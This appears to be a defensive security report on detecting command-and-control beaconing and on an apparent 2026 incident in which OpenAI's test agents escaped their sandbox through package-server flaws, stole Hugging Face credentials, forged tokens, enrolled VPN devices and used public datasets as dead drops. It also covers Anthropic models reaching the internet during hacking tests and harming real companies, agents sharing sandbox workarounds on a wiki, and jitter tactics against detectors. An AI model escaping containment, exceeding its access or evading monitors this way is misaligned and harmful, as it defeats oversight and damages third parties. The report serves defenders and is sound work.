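Skewness and deviation ignore the order of the intervals, and a machine's other connections to the same destination can distort both. A second family of methods uses signal processing to check whether the traffic as a whole repeats at some frequency. AsSadhan and Moura applied this approach to botnets, networks of hijacked machines that check for updates at a programmed interval. They computed how strongly the traffic repeated at each frequency and tested whether the largest peak was too large to be due to chance.

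The best-known method of this kind is *BAYWATCH* (2016), which Hu, Jang and colleagues designed for large company networks. It starts by dividing time into equal slots and counting the connections in each slot for one pair of machines. With N slots and a count of x_n in slot n, the Fourier transform gives a number for each frequency k:

```
X_k   = sum over n from 0 to N-1 of  x_n * e^(-2*pi*i*k*n/N)
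power = |X_k|^2
```

The power at k is large when the connections recur k times over the whole record. For example, if a beacon without jitter connects every 60 seconds and is recorded for an hour in 10-second slots, every sixth of the 360 slots contains one connection. The power peaks at k = 60, a period of 60 seconds, but it peaks just as high at k = 120 and k = 180, periods of 30 and 20 seconds. The extra peaks appear because the transform represents the short pulses as a sum of smooth waves, and the sum must include faster waves to make the pulses sharp.

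Random traffic also produces peaks, so BAYWATCH shuffles the slots, which keeps the number of connections but destroys any rhythm, and computes the power again. According to Daihes and colleagues, the original version does this 100 times. If the highest peak in the real traffic is above, say, 99 percent of the highest peaks in the shuffled versions, the method treats the pair as periodic. A patent from IBM (2016) describes the same sequence, in which a power threshold based on shuffled data leaves a short list of candidate periods.

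The false peaks at 30 and 20 seconds are the other problem, and autocorrelation removes them. It compares the record with a copy of itself shifted by L slots:

```
r(L) = sum over n of  x_n * x_(n+L)
```

Shifting the example by six slots, or 60 seconds, lines up 59 of the 60 connections with another connection. Shifting it by three slots or by two lines up none, so 30 and 20 seconds are not real periods. Autocorrelation also produces false peaks, at 120 seconds, 180 seconds and so on, but the Fourier transform has no peaks there, so 60 seconds is the only period that both methods support.

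### How often the detectors are right

Daihes and colleagues compared BAYWATCH with their own method, MORTON, and with a third method based on WARP, an algorithm that searches the sequence of intervals for a repeating cycle. They used a week of DNS lookups from 16,000 devices in eight companies and assumed that all the devices were clean. They then imitated common attack tools by adding artificial lookups, spaced 2 to 12 hours apart, to a random 5 percent of the devices. They trained MORTON on 10,000 devices and used the other 6,000 for the test.

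MORTON combines each device's lookups across names instead of looking at pairs. It first drops lookups of the 500,000 most popular names on the web and of any name that at least 3 percent of the company's devices looked up. It then counts each device's remaining lookups per hour, which makes 168 counts for a week, and applies a Fourier transform to the counts. A small neural network checks whether the result resembles that of an infected device. Because the counts cover all the remaining names, MORTON can catch a program that spreads its callbacks over several servers.

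The table shows results for the more accurate of two BAYWATCH settings. The ranking score is the chance that a method rates a random infected case above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| | MORTON | BAYWATCH | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, one server | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Ranking score, several servers | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Share of infections found with 1% false positives | 77% | None | None |
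| Lowest false-positive rate at which it found anything | 1% or less | 14.4% | 3% |
| Running time, about 700,000 pairs | Just over a minute | Almost 3 hours | Almost 24 hours |

WARP was the best at ranking single-server beacons, but it detected none of them at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, roughly what a security team can tolerate. BAYWATCH's figure of 14.4 percent is for its periodicity test alone, which its designers had said needed further filtering.

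Even a 1 percent false positive rate can produce many false alerts. The test set had about 300 infected devices and 5,700 clean ones, so MORTON's rates mean about 231 correct alerts and 57 false ones. If only three of the 6,000 devices were infected, which is closer to what a real company would have, the same rates would give about two correct alerts and 60 false ones.

The artificial callbacks also made the test easier than real life, because the same program generated them for training and testing. The neural network had therefore been trained on the pattern it had to find. Because of this, Daihes and colleagues also ran all three methods for a week on live traffic from two companies with 20,000 users, and checked the results with VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many security vendors. MORTON flagged 77 devices, and VirusTotal confirmed 62 percent of them as malicious.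 BAYWATCH flagged 365 pairs, and VirusTotal confirmed 19 percent.

In absolute numbers, that is about 48 devices for MORTON and 69 pairs for BAYWATCH. One device can account for several pairs, so it is hard to say which method found more infections. MORTON's clear advantage is that an analyst has 77 cases to investigate instead of 365. Nobody knows how many infected devices all three methods missed, because the live traffic was unlabelled.

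MORTON would not suit every intrusion. It uses hourly counts, so it can detect only rhythms of two hours or longer. The control program at Hugging Face called every five seconds, which would appear in hourly counts as a few busy hours, not a rhythm. The program also fetched its commands from a public location. If that location is on a popular site, MORTON's first filter would discard the lookups before the analysis.

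Alageel and Maffeis argue that regularity is not enough to detect the malware of advanced persistent threats (APTs), groups that stay inside one organisation for months and take care to look normal. For each pair of machines, their tool, EarlyCrow, summarises the timing and size of packets, the names and web addresses requested, how the program identified itself, its encryption settings and how many requests failed. It also summarises the behaviour of the source machine and the destination. A random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, then labels the traffic.

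One of the simpler of these clues is how often a machine makes DNS lookups. A person browsing the web causes a steady stream of them, because each page loads material from other sites, while APT malware typically looks up one name and keeps using it. Lookups made up no more than 19 percent of the packets in 95.2 percent of APT samples, compared with 38 percent of legitimate samples. Another clue is a machine that contacts three different destinations after only one lookup, which may mean that malware on it carries a list of backup servers. Ordinary flow logs don't include domain names or web addresses, so defenders need fuller recordings to use such clues.

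EarlyCrow reached a macro-averaged F1 score of 93.02 percent with 0.74 percent false positives. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of malicious cases found, and macro-averaging gives each type of traffic equal weight. On encrypted traffic alone the score was 93.72 percent, so encryption did not worsen detection. The best earlier system scored 60.29 percent but produced no false positives.

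These results are stronger evidence than MORTON's artificial test in one respect, because Alageel and Maffeis tested on malware they had left out of the training data. The measurements behind the tool's design cover only the first 15 minutes of each connection, the longest run the malware-testing service allowed. That fits the aim of catching an intruder early, but it is too short to show much about a program that calls every few hours. The paper extends one from 2022, before autonomous intruders appeared, and its legitimate traffic resembles web browsing more than an AI agent's traffic, which, like malware's, can be very regular.

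### What an intruder can change

An intruder controls the timing and destination of the callbacks and can make each measure less useful. No single change defeats all of them.

| Measure | Jitter | Long intervals | Changing destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowley skewness | Little effect if the variation is even | Fewer intervals to measure | Rises if the program picks destinations at random |
| Median absolute deviation | Rises with the range of the jitter | Rises in seconds if jitter is a percentage | Rises if the program picks at random |
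| Connection count | Little effect | Falls | Falls for each pair |
| Fourier transform and autocorrelation | Peaks become lower and wider | Need a longer record | Weaker for each pair |
| Hourly counts for the whole device | Little effect if the jitter is well under an hour | Little effect if the record is long enough | Little effect |

If a program picks its intervals at random from a range, with equal probability, their median absolute deviation is about a quarter of that range. The beacon in the worked example had a range of 12 seconds and a deviation of three seconds. Jitter disrupts the Fourier transform more, because each wait starts when the last one ends. The variations add up, and after many callbacks the program is out of step with its original rhythm.

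Active Countermeasures tested several of these changes. When it lengthened the interval from 30 to 300 seconds without changing the percentage of jitter, the chart of intervals lost its bell shape and looked like noise. AC-Hunter still gave it a histogram score of 100 percent, because the software smooths the chart before scoring it. When the beacon alternated between two servers, each server's traffic looked like an ordinary beacon with twice the interval. Choosing between the servers at random had a stronger effect, because the intervals then fell at multiples of the original, each about half as common as the one before. This gave the chart the long tail that analysts associate with human traffic.

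The defender can respond by grouping the traffic differently. Grouping by name keeps a beacon's traffic together if only its addresses change. Grouping by device works even if the names change, though it also mixes in the device's other traffic. Long intervals hinder the intruder more than the other changes do. Daihes and colleagues point out that a program that delays its calls by more than an hour to avoid detection is also less useful to the attacker. Such delays especially hinder an AI agent, which needs each result before its next step.

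### Which program opened the connection

A flow log can show that a worker contacts the same address every five seconds, but not which program is responsible. Runtime detection, which watches processes, files and connections on a running machine, can identify the program. AC-Hunter works with BeaKer, a companion tool that records the process behind each connection. An analyst who sees a suspicious pair of addresses can click through to the program that opened the connection.

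*Network Beaconing*, from the security-monitoring software vendor Elastic, uses the process name earlier, grouping connections by machine and process before testing them for regularity. A program's connections therefore stay in one group even if it changes destinations, and other programs on the machine do not add noise. The test covers a six-hour window, and its settings include an allowance for jitter and a minimum autocorrelation. Elastic still maintains the approach, and in September 2026 it last updated *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity with High Confidence* (2023), an alert rule that draws on this model and on data from the machine itself.

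A worker might contact an outside address once a minute because of the operating system's clock service, which has been there since installation and which the analyst can safelist. A program in a temporary folder that the dataset loader started ten minutes ago could produce the same timing, and that would be an intrusion. The analyst can tell the two apart by the file, the account it runs under, the process that started it and the time it started, all of which can be found on the machine.

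Scheduled tasks are another useful record. They tell the operating system to start a program at set times, and intruders create them so that their program comes back after a restart. A task that appears shortly before the first callback, and runs at the same interval as the callbacks, explains their rhythm. This helps when the callbacks go to several different names, as in one of the live cases in *MORTON*. IsErik, a piece of adware, ran its code periodically through a script runner built into Windows. Its callbacks were scattered over several names in the DNS log, but they all came from the same repeated script on the machine.

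Host evidence can also be useful without a periodic pattern. A dataset loader has no reason to start a new program that connects to the internet, so even the first such connection is suspicious.

Process names are especially weak evidence on AI workloads because much of the software is written in Python. The model server, the package installer and the intruder's script may all appear in the log as "python", so a defender needs the full command and the parent process to tell them apart. An intruder can also give a program the name of a trusted one, or run code inside an existing process.

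Like firewall rules inside a worker, the sensor is exposed to an intruder with administrator rights, who may be able to stop it or falsify its reports. It can also miss activity inside a virtual machine, as with Claude Cowork. A gateway outside the worker is not exposed in this way, so its log can be used to check the sensor. If the sensor reports no network activity while the gateway records a connection every five seconds, somebody has probably tampered with the sensor.

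## The case that credentials and internal access matter more

Some defenders think controlling identities and internal access matters more than egress filtering and beaconing detection. They say the damage depends mainly on what a compromised workload is already allowed to do: which data it can change, which credentials it can reach, and which systems accept those credentials. Ping Identity, which sells identity software, argues in *What the First AI Agent Hack Showed Us About Identity Security* that these permissions now define a workload's practical boundary more than its container or network does.

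Even under the strict policy described earlier, an intruder has whatever access the worker needs for its job, including the ability to delete files if the job requires it.

The best evidence for this view comes from the Hugging Face intrusion, because the company published a detailed account of its own mistakes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Delinea, another seller of identity products, analysed that account in *Every credential was a read* (2026) and found that the phases in which the agents moved through internal systems made up only 271 of about 17,600 recorded actions.

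Delinea divides the escalation into twelve steps and labels four of them as reads of credentials. Four more are uses of stolen credentials, two are tokens the agents created, and the last two are the malicious upload and the code execution. Delinea therefore overstates when it says that ten steps were simply reads of credentials, but the agents did not have to defeat a login check at any of the twelve. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), a blog post that AI models drafted and a person reviewed, also concludes that after the break-in the agents advanced almost entirely with valid credentials and permissions that Hugging Face had already granted.

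### What each credential gave the intruder

The agents took their first secrets from the worker's own settings, which included cloud keys and a fixed password for an internal database. They had tried to make the worker fetch the metadata address and other remote addresses, but an allowlist in the dataset software blocked every attempt. They then made the worker read its local files, which the allowlist did not cover.

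The agents used the password to log in to the database six minutes after taking full control of a node. Hugging Face found no changes to the data and no sign of bulk copying in its flow logs. The remedy is to keep long-lived secrets out of a worker's settings and issue short-lived credentials instead. An intruder can still use a short-lived credential until it expires, and can request another while on the worker.

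The agents also queried the metadata service from inside a worker's pod and received the node's temporary credentials. The cluster's control interface, which creates pods and provides secrets, then treated the agents as the node. OpenAI reports that one agent could use this identity to read the records of that node and its pod, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for secrets.

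The agents got past those limits by requesting tokens for other service accounts, the identities that programs in a cluster use. They chose the account of the storage driver, which attaches disks to pods, and received tokens valid for 24 hours. The driver's role let it create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule prevented a new pod from running with full privileges and access to the node's disk. The agents created such a pod, took control of the node, and spread to eleven nodes with programs that restarted themselves.

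Three remedies would each have broken this chain at a different point:

- Hugging Face has since blocked access to the metadata service from the pods of all workloads. trackr.live warns that some system components need the service, so an operator has to find the exceptions and test the block before relying on it.
- The storage driver should have a narrower role, without the right to create pods across the cluster.
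- Admission control, which checks each new pod against rules before the cluster starts it, can reject privileged pods. Hugging Face tightened these checks after the intrusion.

A newer Kubernetes safeguard, on by default since version 1.33, restricts the tokens a node may request. According to trackr.live, it probably would not have helped here, because it limits which services will accept the token but does not check whose token the node is requesting.

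The agents controlled a node and had the driver's tokens, so they could read the cluster's stored secrets, including one object that contained 136 keys. Encrypting stored secrets does not prevent this kind of theft, because the control interface decrypts them for any caller with permission to read them.

One of the keys belonged to a connector, an internal service that gave access to many clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for all of them and given it unrestricted administrator rights. The agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. According to OpenAI, the connector listed about 54 clusters that an agent could try.

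The remedy is to give the connector a separate credential for each cluster, with only the rights it needs there. Hugging Face shut the connector down and began rebuilding it. The agents' speed mattered little at this step, since a person with the same credential would have got to the same place "by lunch", according to trackr.live.

Many services identify a caller by a token, a short, digitally signed statement of who the caller is. The agents found the private key used to sign these tokens among the secrets they could read. Anyone with that key can create tokens in other users' names, and services that trust the key will accept them if the other details are right. Unlike a stolen token, which expires, a stolen key works until every service stops trusting it.

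Sources disagree about what the agents did with the key. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's July timeline, wrote that the agents had used the forged tokens only to read their own datasets. OpenAI's later technical report says that on July 12 an agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. OpenAI's report is more reliable on this point because the company had the agents' own records.

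An operator can keep such a key in a hardware module or a cloud key service, which signs data without releasing the key. This prevents theft of the key but not misuse, because an intruder who controls a program that may request any signature can get forged tokens signed. trackr.live therefore recommends a small signing service that checks the user, purpose and lifetime of each token before signing it.

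Hugging Face replaced the stolen key, but services that check tokens keep a copy of the matching public key, in some cases for hours. Until they refresh it, they accept forged tokens that have not expired.

Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN) connected its machines as though they were all on one internal network. Another stolen key, meant for automated build machines, allowed new devices to join the VPN. The network's rules gave any device that joined with this key access to the internal build systems. The agents enrolled devices 181 times, mostly from a rented sandbox outside Hugging Face.

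Hugging Face also restricted network access to its source code. The agents got past the restrictions by enrolling that sandbox in the VPN late on July 12, and within two hours they had copied several repositories. The restrictions treated the sandbox as an internal machine because it had joined with a valid key, so they did not fail technically.

Tailscale, which makes the VPN, says that workload identity federation could have reduced the risk. With federation, a machine proves its identity through the platform it runs on, so there is no reusable key to store. An intruder could no longer join the network just by copying one secret from a cluster, though an intruder on a real build machine presumably still could.

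### Which harms an egress filter affects

Four of the seven steps in Akamai's summary of the incident require no internet connection of their own. The table shows whether each of the main harms an intruder can cause requires such a connection.

| Harm | Connection it needs | Effect of a filter at the internet boundary | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or encrypt data | The workload's normal storage connection | None | Read-only access; backups the workload cannot change |
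| Misuse a permitted tool | The tool's normal connection | None if the tool is on the allowlist | Narrower permissions; human approval for serious actions |
| Move to other internal machines | Internal connections | None | Segmentation; separate credentials |
| Change cloud or cluster settings | The control interface | Usually none | Fewer rights; separate administrators for network rules |
| Use a stolen credential from another machine | One small transfer out | May block the transfer, but not later use | Short lifetimes; checks on where a request comes from |
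| Get data back in a normal response | The requester's own connection | None | Limits on what a response may contain |
| Upload data to an unlisted destination | A new internet connection | Blocks it | The filter itself |

Destroying data requires the least communication. An intruder can put all the instructions in the first malicious file and doesn't need anything sent back. Victims of extortion attacks also lose access to their data, as in JADEPUFFER, which Elastic describes as database extortion run by an AI agent. An egress filter may prevent the intruder from keeping a copy, but the owner still needs a backup to restore the data.

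Permissions limited this kind of damage at Hugging Face. The agents tested cloud commands that would have changed or destroyed resources, using an option that checks permissions without running the command. According to Delinea, the node's role lacked permission for all of them, and Hugging Face's systems also refused 84 operations on stored credentials and cluster keys. These refusals show which rights the agents lacked, but the agents never tried to cause destruction, so the incident did not test the defences against an intruder who wanted to do harm.

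Misuse of permitted tools is harder to prevent, because the workload needs some of their functions. The agents obtained a credential for an application that could write to some of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They changed one repository, proposed an edit and started an automated build. An allowlist that includes the code-hosting service permits all of these actions. According to trackr.live, a separate rule prevented harmful edits to the build scripts because it checked what the build was about to run, regardless of who proposed the change.

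Excess permissions can also let agents get around network controls. On July 19, agents in OpenAI's research environment gained administrator rights on a cluster. With cloud credentials they found, they read 956 secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They then created public load balancers, which accept connections from the internet and pass them to internal machines. OpenAI says this may have exposed part of its research infrastructure. An egress filter covers only outgoing connections, so the agents could open a route into the network without having to bypass the filter.

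### Credentials must leave before an outsider can use them

Supporters of filtering reply that attackers cannot use a credential stolen from a worker on another machine until they have moved it there. The Hugging Face case partly supports this. The agents used the node's credentials from addresses at two outside hosting providers, and most of the VPN enrolments came from the external sandbox. A strict filter on the workers would have blocked the direct uploads that carried many of these secrets out. It would also have slowed the internal steps by delaying the result of each command.

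An egress filter would not have stopped the first theft, because the credentials left in a normal response. The agents made the worker return its settings, which included the credentials, at 04:38 on July 11, and had shared the credentials with each other by 05:04. They did not run their first command on a worker until 16:07, eleven hours later, so at the time of the theft the worker was running no intruder's program for a filter to block.

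Credentials are also very small. A private signing key of the common Ed25519 type is 32 bytes long, while the file that the agents downloaded with a forged token was more than 20 million times larger. A limit on upload volume might catch the file leaving a worker, but not the key. Once an outsider has the key, the file does not have to pass through the worker. The agents downloaded it from Hugging Face's storage to the external sandbox, so a filter on the worker could not have stopped the transfer.

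Defenders can configure a service to refuse a valid credential if the request comes from an unexpected network, as the storage bucket in the earlier worked policy does. Delinea points out that the agents' requests often came from places where the credentials had no reason to be used, but the services they contacted did not take this into account. Hugging Face has since promised stricter checks on network origin and tools to flag tokens that appear in unexpected places.

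Such checks fail if the intruder sends requests from an address they accept, and an intruder on the compromised worker already has the worker's address. Hatagale writes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the agents also sent traffic out through Hugging Face's VPN exit points, which gave it a Hugging Face address. Alerts are a weaker safeguard than blocking the request. AWS can warn customers when someone uses a machine's credentials elsewhere, but trackr.live notes that the warnings may stop if the activity continues, because the system learns to treat it as normal.

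### Segmentation between internal machines

The other reply is that default deny can also apply inside the network. Segmentation divides an internal network so that each machine can connect only to the machines it needs. A connection from a worker to a database is outbound for the worker and inbound for the database, so an operator can block it at either end. Blocking it at both ends also protects against a mistake in one set of rules.

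The internal Hugging Face database that the agents entered was reachable from the workers, so a valid password was enough. The company's main production database accepted connections only through a private link and from listed addresses, and the agents' two attempts to connect timed out. An address list is a network control, so the identity analysts' own evidence includes a success for segmentation, although Delinea presents it as a success for authorisation.

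Segmentation could also have interrupted the escalation earlier. If the worker did not need the cluster's control interface, the operator could have blocked access to it as well as to the metadata address. The agents also probed a public address for the same interface, so the operator would have had to restrict that too. Otherwise an intruder could bypass the internal block by using stolen node credentials from outside.

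Separate rules for every machine take a lot of work. In SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of an expert panel on the incident, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance recommends starting with the one to three most important groups of applications. An organisation can put stronger boundaries around those even if it cannot finely segment the rest of its network.

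Shared services are the main weakness of this approach because they have to connect to several segments. Hugging Face's connector needed access to many clusters, so any workable set of network rules would have allowed that access. Only a narrower credential could have limited what the agents did through the connector.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, finds the same weakness in OpenAI's test environment. Each agent had its own container, but all of them could reach one package server, and many logged in to it with the same credential, so the server could not distinguish one agent from another. Without exploiting a software flaw, agents in supposedly separate tests left messages for each other there. They later turned the shared credential into administrator access. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes more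 generally that limited network access quickly becomes full internet access.

An intruder who controls a whole node also weakens segmentation, because pod-level rules may not cover the node's traffic and other systems may trust the node more than the pod. Firewalls outside the node still work, but they cannot easily identify which program on the node opened a connection. This is a good reason to prevent privileged pods even in a well-segmented cluster.

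The two companies' repairs reflect their different positions in the incident. OpenAI started by restricting outbound access, with fewer permitted destinations, two independent layers of network isolation, and controls that prevent workloads from changing their own boundaries. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing and otherwise concentrated on credentials, metadata access, admission checks and the shared connector. An operator who runs untrusted agents next to valuable internal systems needs both kinds of repair, so Hatagale's checklist lists default-deny egress alongside the identity repairs.

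An operator who cannot do everything at once could sensibly start with the shared administrator credential. It turned the compromise of one cluster into administrator access to others, and an egress filter would not have reduced the credential's rights. If a worker holds few credentials and can reach only one database, most of the remaining risk is that an attacker will send its data out, so the outbound filter deserves more of the effort.

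Excess access also increases the work of recovery. According to Delinea, Hugging Face replaced all the tokens and credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch as a precaution. Flow logs could show that nobody had copied the internal database in bulk, but not which stolen keys somebody still had.

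## Does a list of permitted destinations limit where an intruder can go?

Segmentation and egress filtering let a workload connect directly only to the destinations on its list. But each permitted destination is also a running program with its own connections, and an intruder who can make that program send requests can reach whatever the program can reach.

GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and building software, bases its analysis of the July 2026 incident on this point. People who write an allowlist usually note the destinations a workload needs and ask what data could leave through each one. GitLab thinks they should also ask where each destination can connect, because an intruder who takes over a permitted service can connect to everything that service can. In the notation below, W is a workload and S is a service.

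```
direct(W) = every destination the rules let W contact
reach(W)  = direct(W), plus reach(S) for each service S in direct(W)
            that an intruder on W can make send requests
```

An allowlist limits only the destinations a worker can contact directly. An intruder may be able to reach others through them. Suppose a worker's allowlist has one entry, a package proxy. With that same list, the intruder's reach depends on how the proxy is set up. If the proxy can contact any website and a flaw lets callers choose the address, the intruder can reach the whole internet. If a firewall restricts the same proxy to four public registries, the intruder can reach five destinations, including the proxy, plus any others the registries pass traffic on to. If the proxy has no outbound connections and only hands out packages it already holds, the intruder can reach only the proxy.

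Many online services are built to store what one user uploads and show it to another, so an intruder can pass messages through them by using them normally, without exploiting a flaw.

### How OpenAI's test agents reached the internet

OpenAI ran each training or testing task in its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. According to OpenAI, the rules varied by task. Some containers were supposed to have no outside access. Others could install software through the internal package server, which ran JFrog's Artifactory. Some could also read web pages through a web cache, an internal server that fetched pages under central rules.

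OpenAI dates the earliest attempt to use Artifactory's internet access to May 8. An agent's training task was to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, which its container could not reach. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files and failed. On May 26, other agents succeeded by exploiting a flaw that let a caller choose which address Artifactory contacted.

On the same day, agents in an unrelated experiment got further through the web cache, and OpenAI mentions no flaw in the cache. They found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. The agents could contact Hugging Face to look for data, but Hugging Face also runs programs for its users. They used the tokens to set up a small application there that forwarded requests to other sites, and tested it with a Google search. Fourteen minutes later they used it to set up a second relay. OpenAI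 has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion, but it clearly shows how an intruder can use a permitted site to reach others without exploiting a software flaw.

On June 26, agents exploited a second flaw in Artifactory and gained administrator access. Their activity crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI then rebuilt it, removed the containers' shared login, blocked the functions involved in the known attack and restricted the types of request that containers could make. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. About 35 hours later, just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents used a flaw that OpenAI did not know about to reach an open-source project's public bug tracker through the same server.

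On July 9, an agent took full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound rules blocked the connection, presumably because they ran outside that machine. The agent then went through Artifactory, which Dubach describes as an allowed dependency that became a path to the internet.

GitLab reports that the agents compromised the proxy within about 30 minutes of the start of sandbox testing. OpenAI's dates show 18 days between the first failed attempt and the first success, so the 30-minute figure probably describes a single run. The agents had no published description of the flaws, and Artifactory's code is not public.

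Willison (2026) points out that the notes for the corrected version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. OpenAI may have found some of them in its own investigation afterwards. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues for repairing such flaws quickly. Quick repair protects other customers, but it could not have helped OpenAI on July 8, when nobody responsible for the server knew there was a flaw to repair.

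The allowlist was still useful because it made one server the agents' main route out, so OpenAI could close that route on July 20 by blocking access to the server. If every container had been able to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI would have had no single server to block.

### Ordinary websites as an intruder's network

Once outside, the agents built a working network from other people's services. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which describes the command-and-control channel as "staged on ordinary public web services". Hugging Face had already reported that the channel moved itself around. The table lists the main kinds of route, including the internal one.

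| Kind of route | What the agents used it for | Would a typical allowlist permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal package server | Reaching the internet from OpenAI's test environment, and bringing a stolen 731-megabyte file back in | Yes, because containers install software from it |
| A customer's application on a cloud platform | Running commands outside OpenAI and forwarding requests | Only if the list covers the whole platform |
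| A user's account on a platform for storing software | Keeping tools, stolen credentials and the output of requests | Yes, for a machine that fetches software from that platform |
| Sites for sharing text or testing web requests | Passing on requests and returning results | Rarely |
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | Sending commands to Hugging Face's workers and collecting the output | Yes, because the workers process those datasets |

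The last route is the most difficult for default deny to handle, because the control program exchanged commands and results through the victim's own platform. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) calls this a dead drop, an espionage term for a place where one person leaves something for another to collect. A log of destinations would show a compromised worker using its own company's service, as it was supposed to do. An allowlist for these workers would have had to include Hugging Face, so a rule that checked only the destination would have left the channel open.

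TLS inspection would have helped only a little, because the agents encrypted some of the data themselves. One of them split an encrypted 16-megabyte archive into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Five unreadable uploads might have looked suspicious on a worker that rarely uploads anything, but a gateway could not have identified the archive.

Domain blocklists are even less effective, because an operator cannot block Hugging Face or a large cloud platform without stopping normal work.

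Obscure sites pose a different problem, because the makers of a blocklist have little reason to include them in advance. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that researchers found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were working on a web research task and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their sandbox's restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident. Adding the wiki to a blocklist now does little good, because agents can move to any other site that lets strangers write. Default deny handles this case much better, since few workloads need to contact a small German wiki.

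### Permitting one account instead of a platform

An allowlist entry for a large platform permits every account on it, including the intruder's. The operator usually needs only a few of those accounts, and often needs only to read from them.

Agents obtained the login for a user's account on a software storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and put a malicious package there. On July 13 they asked OpenAI's package server, Artifactory, to fetch the package, and a flaw in how the server processed it let them run their own code on the server. If the server could fetch from any account on that platform, limiting it to well-known platforms would not have prevented this. A rule that allowed only named publishers would have blocked the package because it came from a stranger's account.

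Hugging Face's workers are harder to restrict because they are meant to read datasets from strangers, so the company can't limit their reading to one account. But if it had let them write only to storage it controlled, the control program could not have uploaded its output to the agents' dataset. The agents could still have sent commands and tried to get the output back in the platform's normal responses, but that channel is much slower.

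A name filter can limit traffic to a single account on a service only if the service gives each customer a separate hostname. Otherwise the operator needs TLS inspection, as in Claude Cowork, or an endpoint policy like the one for the storage bucket in the worked policy.

Outsiders must also be unable to write to the permitted account. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens with write access in a single public dataset. If an allowlist had included an account that one of those tokens could write to, the agents could have used that account as a dead drop.

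### Routes left open in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records for cases in which models had reached the internet during hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January, and said a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

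All four took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. Each model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden text. Each had internet access, although its prompt stated that it did not. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfigured environment.

Anthropic contrasts this with OpenAI's case because its own models reached the internet "via an open path" and did not have to exploit a new flaw. The paths still differed from each other.

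| Model | Path to the internet | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The same path as the internal research model | Took administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's personal information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Directly from its container | Took credentials from a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data |
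| Claude Mythos 5 | With credentials it found in the exercise | Published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed, then used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Through the machines it was supposed to attack | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into another company's application |

Opus 4.7 took the simplest path, using internet access that its container should not have had. A default-deny rule on the container would have prevented the connection. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck recommended such a rule and a log of every outbound connection the agent attempts.

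The same rule would not have stopped the internal research model. The model connected to its assigned targets through a gateway, as it was allowed to, and the targets could connect to the internet. This is another case of borrowed reach, which is almost guaranteed in a hacking test because the model is meant to take control of the target. The boundary therefore has to enclose the targets as well as the model. A designer who thinks of a target as a victim can easily forget that the model can use it to connect elsewhere after taking control of it.

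The Mythos 5 incident also shows why even a short list of public registries needs care. People download packages from PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, but anyone with an account can also publish there. The model got a free email address, opened an account and published its package, which stayed online for about an hour. A proxy that allowed only downloads would have let the model install software from PyPI but blocked the upload.

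### Missing, misconfigured and defeated controls

The controls in these cases failed in different ways and need different repairs, though people describe all the cases as escapes. A control is missing if nobody set one up, misconfigured if its settings did not impose the limit its owner intended, and defeated if the settings were as intended but the intruder got past them.

Anthropic's four incidents involved misconfigured controls. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also mentions a case in which there was no such control. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

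In OpenAI's case, the rule against direct connections from the sandbox held, but the agents defeated the restrictions on the package server, and nothing tightly limited where that server could connect. An operator who blamed the sandbox might replace it and leave the server just as exposed.

A misconfigured boundary is the easiest to find. Before a test begins, someone runs a program inside the environment to try to connect to an outside address. If the program connects, the environment isn't sealed. The same check has to run from every machine the model might control, including the targets. A less thorough check would have missed the path that the research model took.

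Anthropic admits that it largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In the spring it had started a company-wide security effort that included blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, but Anthropic overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It now asks partners to seal the environment except for a connection to the model's API, to keep the API keys outside the environment, and to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

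A connection check would not have found OpenAI's problem. A program that tried to open an outside connection from the sandbox would have been refused, as the agent was on July 9, and the tester would have declared the sandbox sealed. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox.

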